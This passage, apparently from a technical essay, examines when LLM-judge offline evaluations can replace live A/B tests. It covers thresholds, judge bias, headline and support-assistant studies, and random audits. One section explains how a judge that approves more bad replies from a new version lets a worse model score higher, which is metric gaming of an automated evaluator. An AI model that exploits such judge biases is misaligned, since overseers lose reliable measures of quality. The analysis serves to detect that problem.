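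The correction subtracts the noise variance from each measured variance. The measured variances are 5 and 0.18 and the covariance is 0.465, so the uncorrected squared correlation is $0.465^2/(5\times0.18)=0.24$. Subtracting noise variances of 1 and 0.09 raises it to $0.465^2/(4\times0.09)=0.6$. The covariance needs no correction as long as the errors in the two measurements are unrelated.

Subtracting the noise removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true value of 0.5, and as much noise as signal in both measurements, the corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

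The errors in the judge's scores and the live results may also be related. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* advises teams to run their judges on A/B test data to see whether the version the judge preferred also did better with users. That is a sensible way to build a record. But if the judge scores the same sessions that supply the live result, an unusual batch of users can shift both measurements. When Schultzberg simulated errors with a correlation of 0.5, the estimated squared correlation averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.6. A team can avoid this by having the judge score separate sessions.

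Live-testing only changes that have already passed an offline check also distorts the result, because subtracting the noise can then remove more variation than the test record contains. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this turns a true value of 0.6 into a perfect 1.

### Ship, test or kill

For a new change, the team sees a measured evaluation gain $x$ and wants to know the risk that the true live effect $\tau_Y$ is zero or negative. Schultzberg assumes that true effects and measurement errors follow normal distributions. Let $\mu_S$ and $\mu_Y$ be the average effects of past changes on the evaluation and the live outcome, $c$ the covariance of the true effects, and $A$ the variance of measured evaluation gains. Given $x$, the live effect is then normal with mean and variance

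$$m(x)=\mu_Y+\frac{c}{A}(x-\mu_S),\qquad v=\Omega_{YY}-\frac{c^2}{A},$$

where $\Omega_{YY}$ is the variance of true live effects. The risk of no improvement is $\Phi(-m(x)/\sqrt v)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. To keep this risk at or below a limit $\alpha$, the predicted effect $m(x)$ must be at least $z\sqrt v$, where $z$ is 1.645 for a limit of 5%. Solving for $x$ gives the gain needed to ship:

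$$x \ge \mu_S+\left(z\sqrt v-\mu_Y\right)\frac{A}{c}.$$

In the example, the average change raises the evaluation by 0.5 points and the live outcome by 0.05. With $A=5$, $c=0.4648$ and $\sqrt v=0.2163$, the threshold is

$$0.5+(1.645\times0.2163-0.05)\times\frac{5}{0.4648}\approx3.79\text{ points},$$

the same figure that Schultzberg reports. Replacing $z$ with $-z$ gives the threshold for killing a change, which is a measured loss of about 3.87 points. Anything in between goes to a live test.

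Before the evaluation, a typical change in this example has a 43% risk of bringing no improvement. A measured gain of 2 points reduces that risk to 19%, which is useful to know but still well above the 5% limit. The next table shows how much the rule can settle at that limit.

| True squared correlation | Gain needed to ship | Shipped | Killed | Sent to a live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.28 points | 0.5% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
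| 0.6 | 3.79 points | 7.1% | 2.5% | 90.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.35 points | 20.3% | 11.1% | 68.6% |

Even when offline results are fairly strongly related to live results, an offline evaluation can replace only about one live test in ten. Doubling the accepted risk from 5% to 10% lowers the threshold to 2.94 points, and the offline evaluation can then decide about one change in five without a live test. A more precise evaluation also helps, but it can't remove the part of the uncertainty that comes from how users respond.

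These figures assume the team knows the true averages and covariances. In simulations where the team had to estimate them from 200 past changes, the share of shipped changes that brought no improvement averaged 3% but exceeded the 5% limit for 13% of the simulated records. Few teams have 200 comparable launches.

### When the judge treats two versions differently

Noise averages out over enough test cases, but a judge that makes different mistakes on the old and new versions stays wrong. Suppose that 70% of an old version's replies are good and only 66% of a new version's are. The judge approves 90% of good replies from either version. It also approves 20% of the old version's bad replies, but 40% of the new version's, because the new style makes bad replies sound more convincing. The scores are

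$$\text{old: } 0.70\times0.90+0.30\times0.20=0.69,$$
$$\text{new: } 0.66\times0.90+0.34\times0.40=0.73.$$

Quality has fallen by four points, but the score has risen by four, enough to clear the 3.79-point threshold. The judge's verdicts are still correct on 87% of the old version's replies and 80% of the new version's, which many teams would consider good. This is the simplest form of metric gaming, because the whole increase comes from bad replies that the judge approves. It can happen without anyone intending it, since a team that tries many prompts and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to select any style that leads the judge to approve bad replies.

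If the judge had approved 20% of bad replies from both versions, the score would have fallen to 66.2%. The loss would look smaller than it is (2.8 points instead of 4), but the direction would be right. In general, if $q$ is true quality, $a$ the rate of true approvals and $f$ the rate of false approvals, with 0 for the old version and 1 for the new, the measured change is

$$(a_0-f_0)(q_1-q_0)+(a_1-a_0)\,q_1+(f_1-f_0)(1-q_1).$$

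Here the three terms are −2.8, 0 and +6.8 points. The error can also hide an improvement. In Schultzberg's own example, the judge approves three percentage points fewer of the new version's good replies, so a real gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25 points. One known cause of such differences is that language models tend to favour text they wrote themselves, so it is particularly risky to evaluate a change of writing model this way.

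Running more test cases reduces random error but does not correct the judge's bias. To correct it, people need to label a random sample of replies from both versions, because checking the judge only on the old version would miss the rise in false approvals. If the judge approves a share $a$ of good replies and a share $f$ of bad ones, the true share of good replies is $(\text{score}-f)/(a-f)$. For the new version, this is $(0.73-0.40)/(0.90-0.40)=0.66$. Only bad replies reveal false approvals, so the team would need about 270 labelled replies per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in $f$ from 20% to 40%.

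### Headlines

Schultzberg applied the whole procedure to Upworthy's tests. GPT-4o mini rated from 0 to 100 how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the live outcome was the click-through rate. After months with faulty randomisation and tests with too few impressions were excluded, 183 headline changes remained. Both measurements were fairly reliable, at 0.93 and 0.74, but the corrected squared correlation between them was only 0.023. At a 10% risk limit, shipping a headline without a live test would have required a gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so the rule required a live test for all 183 changes.

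The evaluation measured clarity and the live test measured clicks, so a weak relation is not surprising. This fits the theory that a headline can gain clicks either by being clearer or by leaving something out. But a model rated the clarity, not readers. The result also doesn't rule out other offline evaluations of headlines, since judges trained on clicks pick winners far more often than chance.

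*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, which Schultzberg wrote with two Spotify colleagues, is about a narrower use of offline predictions, estimating the average effect of one kind of change. In its 417 tests of question headlines, GPT-4o mini's predictions recovered only 39% of the effect on real clicks. To calibrate them, the researchers used other tests to learn

$$\mu(x,y^*)=\text{expected real click rate, given characteristics } x \text{ and prediction } y^*.$$

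Calibration gives the right average under two assumptions. Surrogacy requires the prediction and the known characteristics, such as headline length, to capture everything about the change that affects clicks. Comparability requires $\mu$ to be the same for the new and old headlines.

Even the best calibration recovered only 68% of the effect. The remaining difference from the real effect was not statistically significant, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that flexible calibration "closes the gap". That claim is too strong, because 417 tests are too few to tell whether the shortfall is real. Even perfect calibration here would not establish trial-level surrogacy, because an accurate average would not identify which questions won their tests.

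Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* calls Upworthy a near-ideal case for this method. The outcome is a simple click, the changes are short texts, and language models' training data includes a great deal about what makes headlines engaging. The effects of new layouts, ranking algorithms or prices would be harder to predict. A calibration can also become outdated when the provider updates the model, and renewing it requires new tests on people.

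### Assistants in use

Evidence from working products is more encouraging, though most of it covers few versions. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of an assistant that helps customers of the bank Nubank with card deliveries. Versions with fewer failures according to language-model judges had higher customer satisfaction. In the two best versions, judged failures fell by 20 to 25 points, and satisfaction rose by 37 points on a score that subtracts the percentage of critics from the percentage of customers who would recommend the service. This result favours offline evaluation, and it is based on what customers said rather than how long they stayed.

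But the comparison covers only ten versions and a baseline. The baseline could only look up information and transfer customers to a person, whereas later versions could replace a card, so some of the changes were far larger than an ordinary edit to a prompt. The team also used the evaluation to discard unpromising versions before the live tests, so nobody knows whether customers would have liked some of them.

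In a follow-up, *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) tested candidate models on simulated customers. Across four released versions, they report a high correlation between judges' scores on simulated conversations and judges' scores on real ones. This correlation doesn't measure agreement with customer satisfaction, and with only four versions it must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. They sensibly use the simulation to reject weak candidates and leave small or ambiguous differences to live tests. The model they chose this way raised the share of customers who finished without asking for a person by 8.82 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction.

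A judge can look better than it is when it is evaluated on past tests with many successes. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) points out that the changed page usually wins in published collections of website tests, so a judge that always picks the change scores about 75% to 85%.

The most thorough test comes from Meta. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to predict whether a user would return to a chat assistant within six hours, then used it to score the replies of each version of the assistant in 4,832 fixed conversations. They fitted a formula to earlier experiments, combining this score with other information, including whether the new model came from a higher or lower capability tier than the old one. They then froze the formula and tested its predictions against seven-day engagement in 113 comparisons from eight later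 experiments.

| | Confident predictions | Confirmed | Opposite direction | Unsettled by the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 72 | 24 | 31 | 17 |
| Frozen formula | 75 | 58 | 0 | 17 |

All 31 reversals came from comparisons between tiers, and knowing the tier seems to have corrected them. In the 78 comparisons within a tier, neither method predicted the wrong direction, and the formula was not clearly better than the classifier. Meta mostly needs comparisons within a tier, since it uses the formula to choose among training checkpoints and prompts. Li and colleagues also decided to split the results by tier after seeing them. They use the predictions only to decide which candidates deserve a live test, and the evidence supports this use much better than it supports releasing changes without a live test.

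### Random audits after release

Once a team starts releasing changes on the evaluation alone, it stops collecting live results for those changes. The remaining live tests cover only changes with middling scores, so they may not show when changes with high scores stop improving results. Schultzberg's remedy is the audit experiment, in which the team takes a random sample of the changes it releases this way, keeps a holdout group for each, and compares that group with everyone else. The sample must be random because releases that already worry the team would not represent the rest.

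In the support example with a 10% risk limit, shipped changes should raise the live outcome by 0.38 points on average. If the audited ones fall clearly short of that, the team should go back to live-testing every change.

Schultzberg simulated a team that considers 150 changes per round. From the seventh round on, gains beyond 2 points on the evaluation made the live result worse, as might happen if developers had learned to exploit the judge. Without audits, the team still shipped about 19 changes per round, and 31% of them had no benefit or did harm. A monitor on the remaining live tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulated runs. Auditing 40% of shipped changes detected it in 96% of runs, typically three or four rounds after it began. With these audits, the team shipped 23 bad changes per run after the problem began, instead of 59.

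With these settings, the rule would let about 29 of 150 changes skip a live test, but auditing 40% of the shipped ones would add back about eight tests. The team would still avoid about 21 tests per round, or 14%. An audit doesn't delay the release.

### The next change and the chosen outcome

Schultzberg's strongest assumption is that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones. Pooling different kinds of change can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose prompt edits lower both the evaluation score and the live outcome by 3 units on average, while new models raise both by 3. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. The pooled squared correlation is 0.81, but it comes entirely from the difference between prompt edits and new models, so the evaluation would be useless for choosing between two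 prompts.

A team can fit the relation between offline and live results separately for each kind of change it recognises, but not for kinds it hasn't noticed. In a simulation where one change in five came from a hidden group with a weaker relation, 26% of shipped changes brought no improvement, above the 10% limit.

Training a model to raise an offline evaluation's score can make it unlike the earlier changes in the record. If those changes were prompt edits made for other reasons, the record is a poor guide to how the model will perform live. Such a model needs a live test even if its score is far above the threshold.

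The rule also protects only the outcome the team chose. If that outcome is clicks, a headline that wins clicks by misleading readers counts as a success, and every audit could confirm that the rule works while readers become more disappointed. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their classifier, since a user may return within six hours because the assistant was helpful or because it wasn't. A 5% limit on the main outcome also doesn't prevent harm to secondary measures, such as retention or crash rates. At Spotify, teams roll back about 42% of launched experiments because of such harm, which no offline evaluation had flagged.

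A publisher could instead use return visits months later as the live outcome, but each result would take months. If it uses clicks to predict those visits, the evaluation has to predict clicks, and clicks have to predict return visits. Suppose the squared correlation is 0.6 in each case, and the evaluation is related to return visits only through clicks. The squared correlation between the evaluation and return visits is then $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. With the other settings of the support example unchanged, the gain needed to ship at a 5% limit rises from 3.8 to 5.6 points, and only about 1% of changes reach it.
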